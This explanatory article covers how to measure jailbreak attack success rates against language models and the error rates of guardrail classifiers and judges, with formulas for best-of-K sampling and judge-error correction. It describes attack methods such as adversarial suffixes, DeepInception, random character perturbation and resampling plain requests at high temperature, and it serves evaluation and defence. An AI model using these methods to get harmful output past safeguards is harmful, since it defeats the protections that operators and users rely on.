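# Attack success rates and safety classifier error rates: what published figures predict and how to measure your own

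## What an attack success rate and a classifier error rate measure

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test for which an attack got harmful output from a language model. Researchers publish ASRs for new attacks and new models, and companies that build on those models read them to gauge how safe their own products are. Many of those products also contain a guardrail classifier, a model or rule that screens prompts or responses while the system runs and blocks or flags the ones it scores as harmful. Guardrail classifiers let some harmful text through and block or flag some harmless text, and developers publish error rates for both kinds of mistake.

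Attack success rates and classifier error rates are not interchangeable. A classifier that misses 5% of harmful text does not give attackers a 5% chance of success, and a 60% ASR against a model without filters does not estimate the ASR once filters are added. Tracing a single request through the system shows why.

### The path of a request

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells access to language models through Bedrock, and customers can attach guardrails to it. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service first checks the user's prompt against the customer's policies. If the prompt fails, the user gets a fixed message and the service discards the model's work on that prompt. If the prompt passes, the service checks the model's response. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes much the same arrangement for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where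 classification models examine both the prompt and the completion.

Between the two checks sits the target model, meaning the language model that an attacker wants harmful output from. Its developer has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests, so a request can fail at the input classifier, at the model itself or at the output classifier. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole system as

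Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the prompt. They count an attack as successful only if the prompt gets past the inner filter, the response gets past the outer one, and what comes out is still harmful in the way the attacker wanted. Earlier evaluations, they complain, looked at the model alone.

Refusals by a model and by a guardrail can look much the same to a user, and most results tables don't separate them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a simple way to tell them apart. A guardrail block replaces the model's answer with a fixed string, so anyone who runs the test can search the stored responses for that string. In one comparison, they sent 100 harmful requests to the same model behind two different guardrails, in a format that only one of the guardrails could read. With that guardrail, the system refused all 100 requests, and the guardrail accounted for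 99 of the refusals. With the other, the system still refused 91, and the guardrail accounted for none. The totals alone make the two guardrails look almost equally effective. But the model produced all 91 refusals in the second case, so a team that put the same guardrail in front of a more compliant model could not count on them.

### Attacks, benchmarks and judges

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user uses prompts to try to get around restrictions on the model's outputs, such as its refusals. Some jailbreaks reword the request in a way that a person could have written. Others append an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search that is often gibberish to a human reader. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats both as transformations of a base request, and includes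 the case where the attacker sends the request unaltered.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of requests, usually with a scoring procedure, that lets different teams run the same test. Three benchmarks supply the requests behind many published ASRs. AdvBench (Zou and colleagues, 2023) includes 521 harmful instructions, according to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues assembled 510 harmful behaviours for *HarmBench* (2024) and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The collections overlap. About 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours come from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so good results on two of these benchmarks are not fully independent evidence.

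A list of requests doesn't produce a rate by itself. Somebody has to decide whether each response counts as a success, and the person or model that does this is the judge. Mazeika and colleagues write the calculation as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, x₁ to x_N are the N test prompts aimed at it, f(xᵢ) is the target model's response to the i-th prompt, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the judge marks 31 of 100 responses as successes, the ASR is 31%. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a published ASR is normally the share of goals the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. The two can differ a lot when the attacker gets many attempts at each goal.

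A judge and a guardrail classifier perform nearly the same task on a piece of text, and sometimes the same model fills both roles. Zhang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard as a guardrail, and Chao and colleagues included earlier versions of it among the six judges they compared. Mistakes in the two roles have different consequences. If a guardrail misses something, harmful text continues towards the user, and if it raises a false alarm, someone with a legitimate request gets a refusal. A judge's mistakes don't affect anyone in the conversation, but they distort the published attack success rate. A judge that overlooks harmful responses makes the system look safer than it is, and an over-strict judge makes it look less safe.

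If a team filters responses with a classifier and then judges the remaining responses with the same classifier at the same setting, the measured ASR will be zero even if users received harmful responses. The classifier has already scored every response that passed the filter as harmless, and it will give the same result when used as the judge.

### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

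A classifier that sorts text into harmful and harmless has four possible outcomes.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | Caught (true positive) | Missed (false negative) |
| Harmless item | False alarm (false positive) | Correctly passed (true negative) |

The rates that papers report are ratios of these counts:

- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes: missed ÷ (caught + missed).
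- Recall is one minus the miss rate, so it is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches.
- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly passed).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: caught ÷ (caught + false alarms).

High precision doesn't imply high recall. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) notes that a classifier can be right when it fires and yet rarely fire, or the reverse. The study used a classifier to sort real incidents under a well-known list of security risks, and its precision ranged from 93% for one risk to 13% for another.

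Most guardrail classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system acts. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, for example, blocks hateful or violent content that exceeds a severity threshold, set to "medium" by default. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Each threshold therefore gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, which together are the classifier's operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is fine for comparing classifiers in general but doesn't give the error rates at the one threshold a deployed system uses.

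Operating points are hard to rank. For example, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a miss rate of 15.6% and a false-alarm rate of 26.8% for its new guardrail, pooled over a large suite of tests. Of the thirty-five guards in the comparison, eight had lower miss rates and twenty-five had lower false-alarm rates. Whether the new guardrail's balance is a good one depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how much of the incoming text is harmless.

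### Why the base rate matters so much

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. It is often around half in a benchmark, because the builders wanted enough of both kinds, but it is probably far lower in an ordinary product's traffic. For example, a system might receive 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and use a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. That classifier would be excellent by the standards of the guardrail above.

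| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 ÷ 10,940, or just under 9%. More than ten of every eleven flags land on somebody who did nothing wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of 99%. Writing π for the base rate, r for recall and a for the false-alarm rate, the relation is

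precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + a(1 − π))

When π is tiny, the term a(1 − π) is much larger than the rest, so better recall hardly improves precision here. A classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful texts with the same 1% false-alarm rate would reach only 9.1% precision. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to about 49%.

Overall accuracy is even less useful at this base rate. The classifier in the example classifies 99.0% of requests correctly, but a classifier that never flags anything would get 99.9% right.

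A precision of 9% can be acceptable, depending on what happens to flagged requests. If they go to a human reviewer, the reviewer reads between eleven and twelve requests for each harmful one, which may be affordable. If they are refused, about 1% of legitimate requests are refused, which a company may or may not accept. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a model's internal activations, notes that at a fixed rate of false blocking, more harmless traffic means more false blocks. Doubling the harmless requests in the example would produce 19,980 false alarms and the same 950 catches. The same arithmetic applies to detecting fraud by faked video and voice calls, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes that anyone who reports precision should state the base rate it assumes.

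An operator's logs show only the bottom row of the table, 10,940 requests flagged and 989,060 passed. That block rate of about 1.1% is compatible with a classifier that catches nearly everything or with one that catches nothing and flags harmless requests at random. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a description of a guardrail for AI agents in production, warns that allow and block rates are not estimates of either error rate, and that estimating those requires examples with known labels. Some products make part of this easier. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode", which records what the guardrail finds without acting on it, so staff can review the flags before any customer is refused. Finding the 50 misses among nearly a million passed requests is much harder.

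### An attack success rate is an estimate

Suppose a paper reports an ASR of 65% for a new attack and 40% for an older one, both against the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues use these figures to distinguish a description of the test results from an inference. The new attack indisputably succeeded more often in the test. The claim that it is the better attack is an inference, because it also covers requests that nobody sent and responses that nobody sampled.

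They compare an attack success rate (ASR) to the result of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about the result because the patients represent a wider population. The estimand is the quantity researchers want to know about that population, and the trial's 65% is an estimate of it. An ASR is also an estimate, but jailbreaking papers often omit the estimand, which medical researchers normally state.

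To pin it down, Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model with three components:

- A success criterion, s, which settles whether a given response to a given request is really the undesirable behaviour. Where a company policy defines that behaviour, s is roughly what an expert in the policy would rule. Testers rarely have access to s, so they use a judge as a stand-in.
- A distribution of goals, 𝒟, which is the population of harmful requests that the conclusion is supposed to cover. The benchmark's list of requests stands in for it.
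- The conditions of attack, 𝒞, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. One such condition is whether the attacker developed the attack on the target system itself or brought it over from a different model.

Together with a rule for counting attempts, these fix the estimand. In the simplest version, with one attack prompt and one response per request, it is

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from 𝒟

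where L is the system under attack and τ(P) is the request P after the attacker has altered it. In words, α is the chance that a harmful request of the relevant kind, put to this system by this method, gets a response that truly counts as harmful. L stands for the system as the testers configured it. Put a guardrail around the model and L changes, and so does α. A published ASR for the bare model then estimates something other than what the team with the guardrail wants to know, even if every number in the paper is correct.

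Chouldechova and colleagues give two requirements for comparing ASRs and argue that meeting both is sufficient. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands must be comparable and a difference between them must bear on the claim. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this requirement, however many patients are enrolled. Likewise, confidence intervals around two ASRs can't make their estimands comparable, because they account only for sampling error. The second requirement is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must measure its own estimand accurately. The requests in the test must represent the goals in 𝒟, and the judge's rulings must track s closely enough, and equally well for both things being compared.

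Meeting the second requirement doesn't help if the definition is silly. In their example, a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this precise criterion without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

Red teaming, the general term for structured attempts to find flaws in a system, often aims only to show that a failure exists. One working attack on a company's own product proves that, so the testers don't need to define a population or estimate a rate. They do need to when they want to claim that one system is safer than another, or that a figure from a paper applies to their own system.

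Chouldechova and colleagues wrote about ASRs, but the same reasoning applies to the guardrail's error rates. A miss rate is an estimate for some population of harmful items, and a false-alarm rate is an estimate for some population of harmless ones. The choice of population can matter more than the choice of classifier. When the guardrail in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* screened model responses, it had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on one test set and 56.3% on another. In *The Entanglement Wall*, classifiers with few false blocks on one benchmark blocked many more harmless requests when those requests shared a topic with harmful ones. Anyone who uses 1% in the worked example above assumes that the harmless items in the test resembled the 999,000 harmless requests in the traffic.

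## How requests, attempts and settings determine a published attack success rate

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request on one attempt and comply with the same request on the next. Researchers therefore have to decide how many responses to sample for each request and how to count them. A one-shot rate counts one response per request, while a best-of-K rate counts a request as a success if any of K attempts succeeds. Papers publish both as "attack success rate", and the best-of-K rate can be many times higher for the same attack on the same model.

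### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a particular request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) work this out for p = 0.01 in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400, even though each attempt still has a 1% chance. The formula doesn't apply to an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal, because p then changes between attempts, but extra attempts still can't lower a best-of-K rate.

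The formula applies to a single request, but the requests in a benchmark have different values of p, so putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong answer. If every request has p = 0.02, the best-of-50 rate is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If instead 2% of requests succeed on every attempt and the other 98% never do, the average p is still 0.02, but the best-of-50 rate is only 2%, because extra attempts don't change the outcome for any request.

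For a given average p, the best-of-K rate is highest when all requests share the same p and lowest when each request either always succeeds or always fails. If a paper reports only a one-shot rate of 2%, the best-of-50 rate could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 64%.

Measured rates tend to fall in between. Nguyen and colleagues tried the DeepInception attack on 50 requests against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and measured a one-shot rate of 32%. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts per request would give a rate of about 85%, but the measured best-of-5 rate was 66%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a more lopsided pattern, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts.

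This spread makes it hard to predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks on 159 HarmBench requests against two models and tried to predict the best-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts per request. The simplest method, estimating each request's p from its 100 attempts and applying the formula to each request, gave predictions that were off by 12 percentage points on average and never too high. It underestimates the rate because a request with a small p can easily produce no success in 100 attempts. If p = 0.002, the chance of this is about 82%. The method then estimates p as zero, even though 1,000 attempts would have about an 86% chance of at least one success.

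Feng and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve, a Beta distribution, to the spread of p across requests. Under that model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks as a power of the number of attempts:

rate at K ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/K)^α

Here n is the number of attempts actually made, and α comes from the fitted curve and depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. If 60% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.2, the predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.2, or about 75%. This method cut the average error to 1.7 points. But the curve implies that every request eventually succeeds, and it did not fit the data in *Depth, Not Breadth*, even when modified to allow for requests that never succeed. Anyone who extrapolates this way should first check the curve against the request-level results.

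The ranking of two attacks can also depend on K. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks, ADV-LLM and Augmentation, against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on one attempt, but Augmentation had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, Augmentation led by 93% to 75% under one of their judges. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one response per request. When both attacks were limited to five responses, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not account for the whole reversal. They also did not repeat the runs.

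### Comparing 392 attempts with one

In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared their attack, Generation Exploitation, with an existing one called GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues later examined the experimental set-up to see what each figure measured.

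For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps per request and then sampled one response to the final prompt, which gives a one-shot rate. For their own attack, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 per request. They used a scoring model to pick the most promising response and a judge to decide whether it was a success. The result is close to a best-of-392 rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the judge to pick the response directly made only a modest difference. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

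Generation Exploitation may still be a better attack than GCG, but the published figures don't show whether it is, because Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts at each request and GCG had one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 prompts from its 500 steps worked.

They then reran the experiment with the same 100 requests, sampling 49 responses to each request at every setting. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how readily the model departs from the most likely next word. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose.

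The difference comes from how p varies across requests. With no randomness, a model should give the same response every time, so each request always or never succeeds, and making 49 attempts adds nothing to making one. As the temperature rose, the chance of success fell for many requests and rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. The average chance hardly changed, but many more requests could succeed at least once in 49 attempts. On the smaller 7B version of the model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

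Temperature also affects how reliably a single response reflects the model's usual behaviour. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time when the model always chose the most likely word, and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. The paper recommends at least three samples per request. Three samples help establish what the model usually does, but they often miss rare attack successes, because a request with a 2% chance of success per attempt will fail in all three samples 94% of the time.

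### Plain requests, asked repeatedly

If more attempts alone raise the success rate, a paper needs to show that its attack does better than repeating the original request. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested 17 attacks on eight models with 160 requests. On Llama 2 7B, the best attack reached a success rate of 0.88, compared with 0.31 for the unaltered requests. But the baseline sampled only one response per request, while the attacks could revise a prompt up to 50 times or, in one case, sample 50 responses.

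Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same 160 requests, unmodified, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. They used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 are not strictly comparable. Which model they ran is also unclear, because their main text lists Llama 2 7B and their appendix lists the 13B version for these requests. Even so, most of the other attacks scored below 0.6 on Llama 2, and resampling appears to account for much of the attacks' success.

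Sampling more responses per request can also raise the success rate at temperatures below 2.0, which is unusually high. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 50 unaltered requests at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. With one response per request, none of the 50 succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 50% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers. It was 100% according to a keyword check that only tested whether refusal phrases were absent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

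Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may refuse much more consistently, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for a current product. The comparison would still be unfair with a newer model, because a best-of-50 attack has an advantage over a one-shot baseline on any model that sometimes fails. A team reading a best-of-50 rate should look for the rate of plain requests with 50 attempts. It should also ask how many attempts its own attackers would get, since an operator can keep that number small by limiting retries.

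The K attempts can repeat one prompt or use K different prompts or settings. When the attempts differ, some papers count a request as a success if any of them works. Others compute a separate rate for each prompt or setting and report the highest. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers have used "Top-1" for both methods. If ten prompt templates each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

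*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which the best single configuration of an attack failed on requests where other configurations of the same attack succeeded. A developer who defended only against the reported configuration could leave the model vulnerable on those requests. The highest of several rates is also likely to drop on new requests if the researchers chose that configuration using the same requests on which they report its rate.

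### Whether the requests are harmful, and how many there really are

A high ASR is worrying only if complying with the requests would do harm. Chu and colleagues drew up 16 categories from the usage policies of five large companies, wrote or collected ten requests for each, and had two people check every request against its category. They were surprised that the "political activities" category had some of the highest success rates, over 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy explicitly covered it.

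Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that compliance would clearly break the policy for only one request, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. Most of the requests asked whether the model could do something, such as write policy proposals for a candidate, without naming a candidate, a campaign or an audience, so a model that answers "yes, tell me more" has not produced campaign material. The one clear violation asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it.

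Other categories had similar problems. One of the "adult content" requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. One team made these judgements from one policy, and a stricter reader might move some of the borderline cases. But Chu and colleagues' own results also suggest a problem. Averaged over the eight models, plain requests about political activities succeeded 86% of the time, while the 17 attacks averaged 67%. For malicious software, the attacks raised the success rate, as expected, from 15% to 44%. If models already answer nearly everything in a category, an attack has few refusals to overcome and may just garble the question. A very high success rate for plain requests is therefore a good reason to read the requests before concluding that the model is unsafe.

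Requests that aren't harmful push an ASR up, while harmful requests that are too easy to recognise can push it down. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found a lot of overt wording in AdvBench and HarmBench, such as "without getting caught", which they argue real attackers rarely use. If models have learned to refuse requests because of such phrases, these benchmarks will overstate their safety against attackers who write more carefully.

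In the same study, two researchers at the data-labelling company Labelbox counted near-duplicates. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests had one at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% of its requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at the looser threshold. Chu and colleagues had already noticed 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench. A model that reliably refuses to discuss bombs is credited with 24 refusals, and a confidence interval calculated as if those 24 results were independent will be too narrow.

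### Adjusting for a different mix of risks

The builders of a benchmark decide how many requests each kind of harm gets, and their mix is unlikely to match the harmful requests that a particular product receives. If a paper reports a rate for each category, a team can at least replace the builders' weights with its own:

adjusted rate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_C a_C

where a₁ to a_C are the published rates for the C categories, and w₁ to w_C are the shares of the team's harmful requests that fall into each, adding up to 1. The weights describe harmful requests only, so a category that makes up a tiny part of all traffic can still have a large weight.

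The table applies this to three of Chu and colleagues' categories, using their rates for plain requests, averaged over eight models. The two products and their weights are invented.

| Category | Published rate | Equal weights | Coding assistant | Legal information service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6% | 1/3 | 15% | 10% |
| Malicious software | 15% | 1/3 | 80% | 10% |
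| Unauthorised practice | 78% | 1/3 | 5% | 80% |
| Adjusted rate | | 33% | 16.8% | 64.5% |

An overall rate of 33% would be about double the right figure for the coding assistant and about half the right figure for the legal service, if the category rates held for both.

That condition is hard to meet. It requires the benchmark's requests in each category to be about as hard to get past the model as the team's own. Chouldechova and colleagues note that benchmark builders make little attempt to match difficulty across categories, so the adult content requests may test a model far less severely than the hate requests. Reweighting the categories can't correct for that, or for a category full of harmless requests, and it may increase the error by giving such a category more weight. The 78% for unauthorised practice, which supplies nearly all of the legal service's adjusted rate, is somewhat suspect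 on these grounds, because the attacks averaged only 64% in that category.

Small samples also make category rates imprecise. With ten requests per category, one success gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 45%. Reweighting can't account for a risk that the benchmark left out, because there is no rate for it. The weights also describe the requests a product receives from its current users, whereas an attacker who is free to choose the topic will choose the category where attacks succeed most often. For that attacker, the highest category rate is more informative than any average.

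Reweighting is a rough correction, best used when a team has nothing better. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications built on language models, recommends writing prompts that mirror how people use the application, drawing on real interactions where available, and aiming each prompt at a single risk so that no category gets too much weight.

### What a paper has to report

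Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that a change in the method used to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling procedure changes a measured harm rate even if the model stays the same. A reader who wants to reuse a rate needs to know all of these as well as the model, and papers often leave some out. Chouldechova and colleagues found many definitions of ASR ambiguous and the calculation often missing from the published code. Drawing on their list and on the fuller one in Nguyen and colleagues, a paper should give at least the following:

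- The text of the requests, how the researchers chose them, and the policy that makes them harmful. Without results by category, nobody can reweight the rate.
- The number of responses sampled per request, the number of different prompts or searches behind them, and the rule that turned them into one verdict. Calls to helper models belong in a separate count, because two attacks with equal numbers of responses can differ greatly in cost.
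- The stopping rule. If a search ends as soon as one judge declares success, a second judge never sees the later responses, and its best-of-K rate may come out too low.
- The sampling settings, including temperature and maximum response length. Length matters because Mazeika and colleagues found that measured ASRs fell as the models' responses got longer, which Chouldechova and colleagues suspect reflects mistakes by the judge.
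- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before the user writes anything. A deployed product usually has its own.
- The exact model version and numerical precision. Chouldechova and colleagues got slightly different responses from identical prompts even at a setting that should have removed all randomness.
- The judge's version, instructions and threshold, and whether the attack used the same judge to guide its search.

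Nguyen and colleagues also ask for plain requests tested with the same settings and the same number of responses as the attack. It is even more useful to publish the number of successes for each request, because readers can then choose their own K. Feng and colleagues cite a formula for this from research on code generation. If a request succeeded c times in n independent attempts, its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in K attempts, for any K up to n, is

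1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. One success in 50 attempts gives a 20% chance of success within ten. Averaging these chances over all the requests gives the best-of-10 rate, so a team whose product allows ten attempts could get the figure it needs from a paper that reported only best-of-50.

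## How the judge's errors distort the rate and how to correct them

The calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct. If the judge is reasonably good and a team has enough human-labelled responses similar to those in the test, the team can estimate how much the judge's mistakes change the attack success rate and correct much of the error.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let α be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that an expert applying the success criterion would count as harmful. The judge marks a share of those as successes, its recall or true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly marks a share of the others, its false positive rate (FPR). The successes it reports are therefore a mixture of real and false ones:

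expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues derive this for a one-shot rate and use it to show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, both systems have a true success rate of 0.5 and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected ASR is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. The judge's errors are mostly missed harm on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second, so the measured rates differ even though the judge is equally accurate on both.

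Something like this happens with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for harmful output, which rarely happened with other models. Attacks can cause the same problem. Adversarial suffixes sometimes make a model produce rambling, invented text, and some judges count that as success. Huang and colleagues had to filter out responses containing only end-of-text or unknown-word markers because their judge flagged them.

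False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. Suppose α is 1%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.02, which would be very good by the standards of the audits below. The expected ASR is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0293

or 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. About two thirds of the reported successes are false. If the developer then makes the system ten times safer, so that α falls to 0.1%, the expected ASR falls only to 2.1%. Almost all of what remains is judge error, and further improvements to the system would hardly show.

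The bias can also go the other way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the point where it changes sign. In the notation used here, the measured rate is too high when α is below FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when α is above it. This point is about 29% for the judge in the example, so that judge overstates the success rate of weak attacks and understates that of strong ones. If the judge's error rates are the same for two systems, the expected difference between their measured ASRs is (TPR − FPR) times the true difference, so the gap shrinks but the ranking stays the same.

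A comparison between conditions can be wrong even when the judge's overall accuracy is high, if its error rates differ between those conditions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines this problem outside jailbreaking, using questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. It agreed with a reference rater on 92% of 288 responses, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the follow-up prompt. These rates come from small counts, and a statistical test did not rule out that they were equal. A separate check on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. Using the scorer's labels, a follow-up prompt that expressed certainty raised the share of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral one, but using the reference rater's labels, the increase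 was only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The reference rater was itself a language model, so the 2.3-point figure may also be wrong.

### False positives add up over many attempts

With a best-of-K rate, the judge has K chances to make a false positive on each request. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, and the judge has an FPR of 2% with independent errors. After 50 attempts per request, the measured rate is 64%, the same as if each attempt had a real 2% chance of success. In practice, errors on responses to the same request are probably correlated, which would lower the measured rate, but it would still rise with more attempts.

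In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) examined Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, randomly changing characters in the prompt each time. In one comparison on a small open model, it had the highest ASR of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they adjusted the rates for false positives. They recommend collecting several responses per request that the judge marks as successes, because a single one was weak evidence that the attack had worked.

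Correcting a best-of-K rate requires the judge's TPR and FPR on whole requests, not on single responses. The request-level rates depend on K, and a team can measure them only by having people label enough responses per request to establish whether any attempt really succeeded.

### Solving for the true rate

If TPR and FPR are known, the formula can be solved for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

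Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, which uses an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. It recovers 0.5 for both systems above, since (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 both equal 0.5. In the low-rate example, it gives (0.0293 − 0.02) ÷ 0.93, or 1%.

A team has to estimate TPR and FPR from a calibration set, which is a sample of responses labelled by both people and the judge. Suppose a test produces 600 responses. The team picks 100 at random for human labelling and finds that 40 are harmful. The judge marks 36 of those 40 as successes, along with 6 of the 60 harmless ones, so the estimated TPR is 0.90 and the estimated FPR is 0.10. The judge marks 210 of the other 500 responses as successes, or 42%. The corrected rate is (0.42 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.40, or 40%.

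The correction moves the estimate by only two points here, but it changes the uncertainty a good deal. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, which in this notation is

[ ASR(1 − ASR)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge has labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the calibration set. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two reflect uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In the example, the margin of error is about ±9 points. The uncorrected 42% would have a margin of ±4 points, which is too narrow because it leaves out the judge's errors. Judging more responses shrinks only the first term, so even with an unlimited number, the margin would stay at about ±7 points until somebody labelled more responses by hand.

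Lee and colleagues added a small-sample adjustment to this interval and tested it in simulations with 1,000 judged responses, 200 calibration labels, and a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives canceled out.

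When the attack success rate is low, most of the labelled responses need to be harmless ones, because small errors in the FPR distort the corrected rate most. In the 1% example, where the FPR is 2%, assuming an FPR of 1% gives a corrected rate of about 2%, and assuming 3% gives a negative rate, which analysts normally report as zero. Estimating an FPR of 2% to within one point takes roughly 750 labelled harmless responses. The allocation rule in Lee and colleagues' paper would give about 21 harmless responses for each harmful one.

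### Using the human labels more efficiently

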